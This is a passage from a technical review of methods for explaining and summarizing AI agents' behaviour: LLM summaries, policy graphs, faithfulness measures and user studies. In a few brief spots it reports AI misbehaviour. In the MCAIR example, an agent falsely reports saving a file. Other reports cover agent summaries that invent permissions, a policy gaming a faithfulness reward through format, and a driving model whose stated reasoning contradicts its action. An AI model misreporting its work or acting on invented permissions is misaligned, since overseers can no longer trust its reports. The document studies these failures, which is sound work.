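To choose among $K$ candidates, SySLLM uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. With $\phi(T_i)$ now standing for the embedding of candidate $T_i$, it computes the average embedding and each candidate's distance from it:

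$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \phi(T_i), \qquad d_i = \lVert \phi(T_i) - c \rVert$$

It then sorts the ten candidates by distance and takes the fifth closest as a compromise between generality and detail. Admoni and colleagues explain that candidates near the average tend to contain general statements, while those further away contain more detail about particular situations.

This step never compares the candidates with the logs. If all ten contain the same false claim, the chosen one does too. A false claim in only one candidate can also remain if that candidate is in the middle.

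The results read like a short report on the agent. One agent in the door task sees only a 3 × 3 area. According to its summary, it walks forward until it meets an obstacle, then turns and follows the wall on its right. The summary of a trained Crafter agent describes it as good at gathering wood, stone and water and at making basic tools, but weak at advanced achievements and inconsistent about food and health.

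### Checking the summaries against experts

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students with experience in training such agents. For each agent, three of the students watched a 120-second video and wrote their own summaries, following much the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then broke all the summaries into single claims and matched the claims by hand. A pair scored 1 if the two claims meant the same thing, 0.5 if they partly overlapped and 0 otherwise.

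Recall measures how much of the experts' summaries SySLLM covers. With $K_j$ for the claims of expert $j$, $K_S$ for SySLLM's claims and $m$ for the number of experts, it is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{|K_j|}\sum_{k \in K_j} \max_{k' \in K_S} \text{match}(k,k')$$

If an expert makes six claims, and SySLLM fully matches four and partly matches one, the recall for that expert is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

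Precision measures how many of SySLLM's claims the experts accept. Each expert marked the SySLLM claims missing from their own summary as matched, partly matched or not matched, with the same scores.

| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, wide view | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock a door, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Gap in a lava field | 0.794 | 0.811 |
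| Red door, then blue door | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, trained | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random actions | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.839 |

The 2025 version reported an average recall of 0.814 and an average precision of 0.819. The MiniGrid scores are identical in both versions, so the rise comes entirely from the two Crafter agents. One of these acts at random, and correctly describing a random agent as having no strategy is fairly easy.

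Admoni and colleagues conclude that invented claims are rare. Their example of one is a summary's claim that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which all three experts rejected. But a precision of 0.84 could mean that about one claim in six was wrong and the rest entirely right, or that about one in three was only half right. Some of the rejected claims may be true of behaviour that the video didn't show. Even so, a typical summary is likely to contain a few doubtful claims.

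The experts also differed a lot. For the wide-view agent, SySLLM's recall was 0.50 against one expert and 0.92 against another. Part of the shortfall in recall therefore comes from experts disagreeing about what is worth mentioning.

More importantly, a summary can agree with the experts and still be wrong about the policy. The experts saw two minutes of behaviour and, like the language model, had to guess the reasons for it. If both assume that an agent turns right to follow a wall, their summaries match whether or not the wall affects the turn. The ready-made, plausible claims may also have swayed the experts who judged them, which would inflate precision.

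Admoni and colleagues also compare the summaries with performance figures. For example, they support the claim that the wide-view agent turns towards the nearest key or door by citing its 93 percent success rate and average of 20 steps per episode. These figures fit the claim, but would also fit any other quick way of reaching the door. A much better test would be to count in the logs how often the agent turns towards the nearest key or door, and the captions should make this easy.

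### Runs that are already text

The instructions, tool calls and results of language-model agents are already text, so they don't need captions, but the amount of text makes the runs difficult to describe. The automata of Cho and colleagues reduce each message to the name of an activity, which leaves out everything the agent wrote about its plans. Two other systems keep some of that text.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, built a workspace for researchers who leave an agent to work on a question and come back hours later. They first interviewed 12 researchers and engineers, who all found it hard to reconstruct what their agents had decided and why. One had discovered by accident that an agent had set the sample size to 20 instead of 2,000.

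Atlas takes a research goal, lets an agent work on it, and shows the run as a tree. The goal is at the root, and each node is one turn of the agent. Branches show the paths that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with its reasons for ruling them out. Clicking on a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was meant to serve the goal. The reader can also view the papers, hypotheses and experiments from the run as a table, timeline or graph, and trace each one back to the turn that produced it.

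In the main study, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on questions of their own, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. On average, a run took the agent 84 minutes and produced 170 items. Participants rated how well they could follow the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window. Their median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat window, on a scale of 0 to 20. The chat window contained the same rejected and deferred paths, but participants often failed to find them.

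These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the run. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't establish whether Atlas makes people better at verifying an agent's work. One encouraging example comes from a week of free use by six of the participants. The chat summary had led one of them to believe that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never managed to retrieve the dataset.

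The tree depends on notes that the agent writes about its own decisions. In some phases, the prompt requires the agent to list two or three deferred paths unless only one path is plausible. The average run has 22 deferred paths in 16 turns. Some of these may be real alternatives that the agent considered, and others may exist only because the prompt required them. Atlas also covers only a single run, so it shows what the agent did with one goal, not what it tends to do.

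A codebook lets people compare many runs. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 565 sentences about agent behaviour from 20 research papers and sorted them into 10 actions, such as planning or reflecting, with 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. Their tool splits each turn in a run's log into what the agent observed, thought and did. A language model then picks out the passages that indicate a behaviour and labels them at all three levels. For difficult passages, it can use a library of cases that people have already decided. The reader sees how often each action occurs, a short summary of each phase of the run, and the exact quote behind every label.

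Gao and colleagues applied the tool to 100 runs from each of three agents. Two of them, SWE-agent and HyperAgent, fix software bugs but differ in style. Carrying out actions makes up 29.5 percent of SWE-agent's labels and 17.3 percent of HyperAgent's, while reasoning makes up 15.7 and 24.0 percent, respectively. When the researchers drew different sets of 25 runs, profiles of the same agent were much more similar than profiles of different agents.

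The finer labels can suggest causes of failure. In one failed SWE-agent run, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it couldn't run the server, and submitted the changes anyway. In a sample of runs, a similar pattern appeared in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. This is weak evidence, since a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in three.

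The finer labels are also the least reliable. To test reliability, two people labelled the same 90 quotes. The table shows how often they chose the same label. It also shows Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Level | Same label | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Action (10 categories) | 86% | 0.81 |
| Sub-action (46) | 48% | 0.44 |
| Finest category (120) | 30% | 0.27 |

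At the finest level, three language models agreed with each other much better than they agreed with a person. κ was about 0.65 among the models, on passages all three had picked out, but only 0.27 to 0.33 between the models and a person. The models seem to read the categories differently from people, so agreement among models is a poor sign that a fine-grained label is right.

Even a correct label doesn't show whether the behaviour is good or bad. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 runs from 126 combinations of a language model and the software around it. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 combinations and less likely to succeed in 48. They suggest that a long sequence of actions after an error can mean persistent repair in one agent and a failure to recover in another. A summary such as "the agent makes many errors" therefore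 needs a comparison with the same agent's successful runs.

### Where written summaries go wrong

Some errors come from the captions. The MiniGrid captions rely on the game's own data, so they should rarely be wrong. A robot in a kitchen would need a vision model to describe what its camera sees, and the language model would treat every misnamed object as a fact. The language model also can't report anything the captions leave out. The captions may also explain the claim that the Crossing agent checks for walls. If they mention nearby walls at every step, the language model could easily mistake this for something the agent does.

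Other errors arise in the summary itself. The 2025 version by Admoni and colleagues prints the full summary of the wide-view agent, and several of its statements don't hold up:

- It refers to 70 episodes. The researchers recorded 50, and the number 70 probably comes from the step limit in the prompt.
- It infers that the agent has a limited range of vision and has to move closer to distant objects to detect them. In fact, this agent could see every cell in front of it. The summary of the short-sighted agent contains nearly the same statement, so it doesn't separate two agents that the researchers built to differ in exactly this respect.
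- It finds no evidence of the agent getting stuck and mentions no failed episode. The agent fails 7 percent of the time, so 50 episodes should include three or four failures, and the chance of having none is below 3 percent.
- It suggests that variation in the agent's actions may let it discover and adapt to new paths. The agent had finished training and could no longer learn anything.

The experts nevertheless gave this agent's summary a precision of 0.864. Both versions used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

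The last statement in the list is an invented motive. Motives are particularly hard to check because the logs contain only what the agent saw and did. In the original corridor, the agent stays put with probability 0.1 at each step, so about five runs in 50 include a pause at the doorway purely by chance. A language model trained on human writing could well explain these pauses as the agent checking the next room, because a person who stops in a doorway is often doing that.

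Rare behaviour can be lost in sampling or in any round of summarizing. If an agent does something in one run out of 20, a sample of 50 runs has a 92 percent chance of including it at least once. A sample of five runs, as in Crafter, has only a 23 percent chance. The MiniGrid prompt asks for inconsistencies as well as recurring patterns, but an event that only one of several partial summaries mentions could easily be cut. This is a serious drawback when the rare event is the most important one, such as a fall into the pit.

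Summarizing in stages can also add errors. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, point out that repeated merging can amplify a language model's hallucinations. The final stage of SySLLM receives only the partial summaries, so it can't detect errors in them. It also can't calculate overall frequencies if the partial summaries use words such as "often" instead of counts. Ou and Lapata got better summaries of legal and narrative texts by giving the later stages relevant passages from the original. The same approach should work for logs, with the captions as the original text.

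Summaries that an agent writes about its own work have similar problems. *MCAIR* (2026) describes an agent that claimed in its final report to have saved a summary of a document to a file. The agent added in brackets that this was "hypothetical", because it couldn't access the document. MCAIR uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to flag such reports and send them back for revision. The agent still mentioned the saved summary in its first revision and said only in the second that no file existed.

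Such errors can change what the agent does next. When a long run no longer fits into an agent's context, the agent often writes a summary and continues from it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines how often these summaries contain rules that nobody gave. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2 to 2.4 percent of the summaries and an invented permission in 0.1 to 1.3 percent. They read only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. An invented permission is probably more dangerous, since the agent may then do something its user never approved.

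### Attaching clips to claims

In the 2025 version, Admoni and colleagues propose that a summary show clips from the logs for each pattern it describes. They expect this to reduce invented claims, because every claim would need some visible support. They haven't tested the idea, and the 2026 version still lists combining text and pictures as future work.

Clips should work well for claims about particular actions. For example, someone looking for a clip of the Crossing agent checking for walls would probably find only clips of it walking past them. Clips are less useful for claims with words such as "consistently" or "never" because, as with HIGHLIGHTS, a few clips don't show how often something happens.

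Genuine evidence can also be open to interpretation. The codebook tool attaches an exact quote to every label, which proves that the agent wrote those words, but the two people who labelled the same quotes agreed on the most specific category less than a third of the time.

The clips would be more informative with a count from the logs and an example of a run that doesn't fit the claim. Suppose a summary says that the corridor agent pauses at the doorway to check the next room. A clip of a pause there would seem to confirm this, but the counts would show that the agent pauses just as often in every other state on the way to the goal.

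## How faithful a short explanation can be

Counting pauses in the logs can show whether one sentence about an agent is true. A whole explanation is harder to check, because it can agree with the policy in one respect and disagree in another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common measures of faithfulness for explanations that mark which parts of an input mattered to a model. It finds that any two of the measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The measures differ in which comparisons they make with the model, what they count as agreement, and how they combine the results into one number. Anyone who measures the faithfulness of a policy explanation has to make the same choices.

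Such a reversal can occur even in the original corridor, where the agent steps right with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays put. The table compares two explanations of that agent. One is the sentence "always steps right", and the other is an exact copy of the policy that draws its own random actions.

| Measure | "Always right" | Exact copy | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action matches the agent's | 90% | 82% | |
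| Whole run matches the agent's | 59% | 37% | |
| Expected return from state 1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

By the first two measures, the false sentence "always right" is more faithful than a perfect copy of the agent, because the copy rarely pauses at the same moments as the agent. Comparing action probabilities instead of single actions fixes this. The copy then matches the agent exactly, and "always right" is off by 0.1 in every state.

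### What each measure leaves out

The most common measure is agreement on the next action, often called fidelity. With $\hat\pi$ for the simplified policy that a reader would take from the explanation, it is

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

*ReShap* (2026), a method for approximating a game-playing agent with a more readable policy, still uses this formula. As in the test of CAPS, every mismatch counts equally. The score also depends on which states the researcher puts in $S$. If they all come from ordinary runs, a high score gives no information about how closely the two policies match in unusual states. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a policy can appear optimal and still behave unpredictably in such states, and argues for searching for them systematically.

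Agreement on actions also leaves out where the actions lead. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, argue that describing policies by their actions can be misleading, especially when chance affects the outcome. They instead compare the states that policies visit. This is a useful second check, but a plain count of visits leaves out their order, so it can't distinguish an agent that circles a block clockwise from one that circles it anticlockwise.

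For explanations that group states, one can measure the value error within a meta-state, which is how far the values of its states lie from their average. In room A of the corridor, the average value is 0.48, and the three states lie 0.11 below, 0.01 below and 0.12 above it. This makes the group look rather mixed, although the agent behaves identically in all three states. Conversely, the robots bound for the kitchen and the garage could share a group with no value error.

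Another test lets the simplified policy play and measures its reward. A low reward suggests that the explanation has left out something important, but a high reward doesn't show that it is faithful. "Always right" gets more reward than the corridor agent because it leaves out the pauses. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a decision tree meant to stand in for a trained network also outperformed it, so the tree must have acted differently from the network. The researchers nonetheless chose the tree for a study of Ms. Pac-Man, partly because it scored higher, and asked people to predict the tree's actions.

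Stability is how little an explanation changes when the starting state, the sample of runs or a setting changes slightly, as in the tests of SSX. An explanation that changes with every sample is hard to rely on, but a stable one can still be false. For example, "The agent is trying to win" would be perfectly stable for any agent, whether or not it was true. Some policies also switch behavior abruptly, and a faithful explanation has to change at the same moment. Pacman, for instance, may turn around and chase the ghost once it has eaten a pill.

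Researchers who build simulators for training agents have a similar problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) ranks standards for a simulator from the strongest, matching whole trajectories, to the weakest, matching only the value of the best policy. A policy graph is in effect a small simulator. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes it as a model of both the agent's choices and the environment's responses, and notes that the two are hard to estimate reliably. To meet the strongest standard, a policy graph would therefore have to predict whole runs.

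### Predicting more than one step

Suppose an explanation predicts the agent's next action correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it predicts a run of 20 steps correctly is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

For a 90 percent chance of getting all 20 steps right, the explanation would need to be correct about 99.5 percent of the time at each step.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, and the share of runs an explanation gets completely right depends on how they cluster. With 95 percent agreement per step, an explanation could get 19 out of 20 runs completely right if all the errors fall in one run, or none if every run contains exactly one error.

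Grouping states also causes errors. In a policy graph with one node per room, the arrow from room A to room B has a probability of 0.3, the equally weighted average over states 1 to 3. According to this graph, the agent leaves room A within two steps with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. The true probability from state 1 is zero, because room B is three steps away.

| Steps | Probability of having left room A, from the graph | True probability from a random state in room A | True probability from state 1 |
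|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The graph is accurate for one step from a random state in the room, but not for two. An agent still in the room after one step has probably moved closer to the doorway, so its chance of leaving on the next step is 0.43, while the graph still gives 0.3.

Topin and Veloso accept this kind of error in their Abstract Policy Graphs. They make a Markov assumption: the next group depends only on the current group, not on how the agent got there. To measure the resulting error, they used their graphs to predict the distribution of the agent's actions $n$ steps ahead in factory tasks with 15 items, and compared it with the true distribution. The predictions were consistently correct in tasks without chance. In two versions where making an item uses up each ingredient only some of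 the time, accuracy fell gradually as $n$ grew. They attribute the decline to averaging transition probabilities and consider the assumption reasonable.

This test is better than next-action agreement because it covers the arrows as well as the actions. But it checks only the action at step $n$, not the path. The corridor agent has the same action probabilities in both rooms, so the two-room graph would pass perfectly for any $n$, even though it is wrong about which room the agent is in.

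How much the error matters depends on the question. The graph gives an average of $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ steps to leave room A, exactly the true average from state 1. A reader can therefore rely on the graph to estimate how long the agent takes to cross the room, but not to determine whether the agent could enter room B within the next two steps.

### What a guarantee on reward covers

Grouping states with nearly the same action values should cost little reward. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove a limit on this cost. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the optimal action values of any two states in a group differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. They then replace each group with a single state whose rewards and transitions are weighted averages, find the best policy for this smaller problem,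 and apply it to the original states. For a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in every state. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging changes each action value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The action that looks best in the smaller problem is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best one, because its value may be too high and the other's too low.
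3. A loss of this size at every step adds up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much over the whole discounted future.

No policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$. This threshold is 0.1 for a discount factor of 0.8 and 0.005 for 0.99. In room A, the optimal values of stepping right are 0.41, 0.51 and 0.64, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.23. The bound then allows a loss of 11.5, although no policy can earn more than 5 under these assumptions. The actual loss is zero because stepping right is the best action everywhere in the corridor.

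Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for groups of states with similar rewards and transitions. One can check this similarity without first solving the task, but the bound is much weaker and gets worse as the number of states grows. For the six-state corridor, it is $1{,}250\,\varepsilon$ instead of $50\,\varepsilon$.

Even a tight bound would not show that an explanation is faithful. The bound limits how much reward the simplified policy loses compared with the optimal policy, but the agent being explained may not follow the optimal policy. Suppose two routes to the goal are equally long, and the agent always takes the left one. A simplified policy that always takes the right one loses no reward, yet it predicts the wrong route on every run. If the agent plays badly, a near-optimal simplified policy will leave out the agent's mistakes because it describes good play.

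*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, from April 2026, uses the same bound to build policies that people can read. The user supplies a list of yes/no concepts, such as whether a paddle is above a certain height. An algorithm picks a fixed number of them, and all states with the same answers form a group. The algorithm tries to pick concepts that put states with different action values in different groups.

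A small example in the paper has four states in a loop, with a reward of 1 for each step spent in state 1 or 3. If the only concept is whether the state's number is even, the agent can stay in states 1 and 3 and leave the other two, for an average return of 9.5. If the concept is instead whether the number is divisible by 3, state 1 is grouped with states 2 and 4. The agent then leaves state 1 when it should stay, and the average return is 9.1. These figures fit a discount factor of 0.9, for which the bound on the loss with the second concept is 380, while the largest actual loss from any state is 0.9.

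Using very few concepts can lower a policy's reward. In the pole-balancing task, with rewards scaled from 0 to 100, policies with two concepts reached at most 38. With three concepts and classifiers that detect them with 95 percent accuracy, the reward was 77. When the classifiers were perfect, the algorithm for choosing concepts outperformed three simpler methods in four of five tasks. Its choice depends on estimated action values. If these are off by up to $\delta$, the value differences within a group can be up to $4\delta$ larger than with the best choice of concepts.

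The method trains a new policy on the chosen concepts. This works well if the new policy replaces the old one, because people can then read the policy in use. If the new policy is instead meant to explain the old one, a separate check would still be needed that the two behave alike.

### When real examples give a false impression

Methods that show clips or key states have a different problem, selection bias. Every item is real, but the set can misrepresent the agent's usual behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that importance measures tend to highlight extreme behaviour, in states where the agent could do very badly. Suppose a delivery robot's choices matter most when it is close to people, which is 2 percent of the time. A summary of its five most important moments could show only close encounters, and a viewer might think the robot is constantly dodging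 pedestrians.

Showing only the most likely behaviour can also mislead. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out that each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not fit the most likely behaviour of the team. For example, suppose that one of two robots, chosen at random each day, cleans the kitchen, and the other cleans either the hall or the garage. The kitchen is the most likely place for each robot, so showing each robot's most likely task would put both in the kitchen, which never happens.

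One remedy is to show more kinds of situations, which HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and Amitai and Amir do by leaving out near-duplicates. But each kind then appears about equally often. If the delivery robot's summary had one clip for each of five situations, close encounters would make up a fifth of the clips instead of 2 percent.

Frequency labels address this directly. A clip could carry a note such as "2 percent of driving time", similar to what Amir and Amir suggest. But the labels depend on how someone decides which moments count as the same situation. If "close to people" includes everyone within 50 metres, the percentage will be much higher than under a narrower definition, and the clip will be less typical of the moments it represents.

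Random samples need no such grouping. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), which tested showing people what would have happened after a different action, repeated its main study with states drawn at random from recorded runs, to reflect the agents' typical behaviour. But random clips often miss rare events. Five clips would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one of the delivery robot's close encounters, and raising that chance to 90 percent would take 114 clips. It therefore makes sense to show random and selected clips side by side and label them.

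Adjustable detail, as in CAPS, lets the user start from a small graph and split its groups further. This works well if the small graph gives some hint of where to look. If one state in 100 within a group leads to an accident, the group may look harmless, and the user has no reason to split it.

Of these remedies, frequency labels are probably the best at correcting a false impression of what is usual, because they show how common a behaviour is without removing the rare clips. Coverage and adjustable detail mainly help people find behaviour they would otherwise miss. None of the remedies can show behaviour that never occurred in the recorded runs.

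### Agreement with how the policy decides

All the measures so far compare an explanation with what the agent does. An explanation can pass all of them without being mechanistically faithful, that is, without matching how the policy computes its choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference in driving models that write their reasoning before they act. Given a camera image, the model writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move and a short plan such as "keep lane". It then outputs a path for the car.

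The written reasoning is mechanistically faithful if it determines the path. One could test this by changing the plan from "keep lane" to "turn right" and checking whether the car turns right. If the car stays in its lane, something other than the text must have determined the path, so the text doesn't explain it.

The formal definition is stricter. It lets each stage depend only on the one before, so the path has to follow from the plan alone. This resembles the Markov assumption in policy graphs, and it seems too strict for driving. The words "turn right" don't specify how sharply the road bends, so even a model that carries out its plan has to use the image again.

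Training a model directly on such interventions is generally impractical, so Foutter and colleagues use five behavioural consistency checks instead. These include whether the description fits the image, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the plan. The researchers prove that a mechanistically faithful model passes all five if the checks make no errors. An unfaithful model can also pass, because it can compute its path separately and still write a text that happens to fit.

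They trained a second network to recognise inconsistencies and used it to reward the driving model for consistent reasoning. The table shows the results on German roads, which did not appear in the training data.

| Training | All five checks passed | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Plus reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Plus reward for accurate paths and consistent reasoning | 61.4% | 4.32 |

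The reward for consistency clearly worked, though accuracy fell slightly. The failures tend to occur in the same scenes. If the five checks failed independently, the last model would pass all of them in only 34 percent of scenes. One reservation is that the same language model, Gemini, labelled the data for the second network and judged the final results. On individual checks, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases.

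A second experiment comes closer to testing causes by using an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Each hazard should change both the model's reasoning and its path. The model trained for consistency got both right, and gave the hazard as the reason, in five scenes (7.6 percent), compared with three (about 4.6 percent) for the best alternative. This difference is too small to show an improvement. The failures are more informative. In one scene, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist, and then sped up.

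*Why2Speak* (2026), published a month later, found no measurable benefit from a different reward for faithfulness, based on how much a policy's behaviour changed when the researchers disturbed its written reasoning. Most of the change came from disturbing the text's format rather than its meaning, so a policy could earn the reward by relying on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content. The two papers' results are compatible because they tested different rewards, but the second shows how easily a measure of faithfulness can fail once a model is trained on it.

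Meta-states and key states have no written plan to overwrite, but one can change the environment instead. For example, moving the corridor's doorway behind the agent would show that the agent isn't aiming for it. Such a test still examines behaviour, but it can rule out a wrong explanation of its cause that ordinary runs would never contradict.

### How much to leave out

A complete copy of the policy would be as hard to read as the policy itself, so some loss of faithfulness is necessary. LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, states the trade-off as a formula. As *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it, LIME explains a model $f$ near an input $x$ by choosing the simple model $g$ that minimises

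$$L(f, g, w_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ in the neighbourhood $w_x$ of the input, and $\Omega$ measures how complex $g$ is. The size penalty in CAPS does the same job as $\Omega$ for policy graphs. In both cases, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

Luss and colleagues argue that explanations should leave out detail because groups based on actions are precise but too fine-grained for people to see the overall pattern. McCalmon and colleagues also say they favour concise, readable graphs over a perfect fit to the data. The corridor example supports this view. The sentence "it crosses room A, goes through the doorway and carries on to the goal" leaves out the pauses, but these affect only the timing, and most readers would do nothing differently if they knew about them.

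The objection is that the omitted cases may be the ones that matter. In the corridor with the pit, suppose the agent always steps right, except that it steps down from state 2 one time in 100. "Always steps right" then matches 99.8 percent of its actions, but it is a bad explanation for a supervisor because one run in 100 ends in the pit. The rare action does much more harm than its frequency suggests, and an average over all steps hides this.

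Weighting each mismatch by how much it could reduce the reward, as VIPER does when it fits a tree, would make the error much more visible. But the right weights depend on what the explanation is for. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know about the pit, but someone comparing the average speed of two agents can ignore it. When US lenders refuse credit, they must send a notice that lists only the principal reasons for the decision, but these have to reflect its actual basis. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that the purpose of such a notice, and the rules for it, can justify some choices of measure and leave others open.

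A short explanation can often include the important exceptions. "It steps right, but about one run in 100 ends in the pit" is hardly longer than "it always steps right". Finding the exception is harder. If one run in 100 ends in a fall, someone would have to record about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

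## What people learn from each kind of explanation

Researchers measure what people learn from an explanation by showing it to them and then testing them. In most tests, people say what the agent is trying to do, what it will do next, or whether it is better than another agent.

### Recognising what an agent is after

Luss and colleagues tested SSX in 2022 with their two Minipacman policies, EAT and HUNT. Participants first read what each policy was rewarded for, then chose "Hunt", "Eat" or "Unclear" for each explanation. Everyone answered ten questions with SSX pictures and ten with Viper-D, a visual form of VIPER made for the study. Viper-D shows five rules in words, with three boards that mark where Pacman, the ghost and the pill can be under each rule. The researchers received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds and removed five that were probably repeat submissions.

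People identified the policy correctly more often with SSX than with Viper-D (p = 0.01). They marked under 5 percent of the SSX explanations as unclear, compared with over 25 percent for Viper-D. If "Unclear" counted as wrong, these answers may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Guessing between the two policies instead would have added more than 12 percentage points to the Viper-D score and less than 3 to the SSX score.

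The instructions also described the pink board in each SSX row as the "target state", so participants knew it was a goal, but they got no similar hint for Viper-D. A third condition, with pictures of boards drawn at random from the same runs, would have shown whether the choice of strategic states mattered. Without it, the study shows only that pictures of boards are easier to read than rules, at least for a small board game. Participants were also asked only about the policy's aim. A person can recognise HUNT without knowing Pacman's next move or whether Pacman will ever reach the pink board.

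EAT and HUNT have opposite aims, so they are fairly easy to tell apart. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also from 2022, tested finer differences. The researchers trained four agents to drive on a simulated motorway and three to play Pacman, each with different priorities. Participants were given pairs of rewards, such as those for normal pills and power pills, and said which one the agent prioritised or that it was indifferent. After exclusions, there were 127 participants for the motorway and 159 for Pacman, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

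Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation: HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips around random moments, or still images with reward bars, taken from the middle of the clips in either set. The bars improved accuracy in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS clips were better than random clips in Pacman (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway, where the researchers think the agents had too little room to behave differently. Among people who saw the bars, choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS rather than at random made no significant difference overall.

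The researchers acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, because they show which rewards an agent expects and the questions were about which rewards it prefers. People still found it hard to recognise which reward an agent preferred when the preference was close. The table shows how often they answered correctly in two such cases.

| Explanation | Motorway: speeding up over changing lanes | Pacman: blue ghosts over normal pills |
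|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random stills with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS stills with bars | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among three answers would give 33 percent, so people did no better than chance on the Pacman agent with any of the four explanations. Normal pills fill the maze, so a viewer who keeps seeing the agent eat them may well conclude that it prefers them. The groups were small, so some of the differences between rows may be due to chance.

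Huber and colleagues had earlier added saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS clips and tested them with people. According to the later researchers, the maps contributed little to people's understanding and were hard to interpret correctly. People also had to read the maps while the video played, which is one reason the later study used still images with its bars.

In 2026, Admoni and colleagues compared text summaries of agents with video clips. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and kept 192 after exclusions. Each person saw summaries of three agents that try to unlock a door: the wide-view agent, the short-sighted agent and one that acts at random. Some people read SySLLM's text, and the others watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. For each summary, each participant picked the matching agent from three 20-second videos.

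Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. This is only weak evidence that text and clips work equally well. With about 96 people per format and accuracy around 70 percent, such a test would miss a real difference of ten percentage points about two times in three. The researchers also chose agents that behave very differently, and people can recognise an agent that moves at random without a detailed summary.

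### Predicting what the agent will do

McCalmon and colleagues tested in 2022 whether people could use a policy graph to predict an agent's next action. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw one picture from the Mountain Car task, showing the car on the left slope, at the bottom or on the right slope. Three groups also saw a graph, made by CAPS for one group, by Topin and Veloso's method for another and by Zahavy and colleagues' method for the third. These workers first picked the node that matched the picture. The researchers then revealed the right node and asked for the agent's next action. A fourth group saw no graph and answered only the question about the action.

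| Graph | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80 percent for CAPS and 10 percent for the next best graph. Those figures cover only the 20 people per graph who took longest to answer, so they represent 16 and 2 people. Among all participants, the figures are 70 and 16 percent, still a large difference. The four groups total 163 people, as Liu and colleagues report in the journal version, although the conference paper mentions 120.

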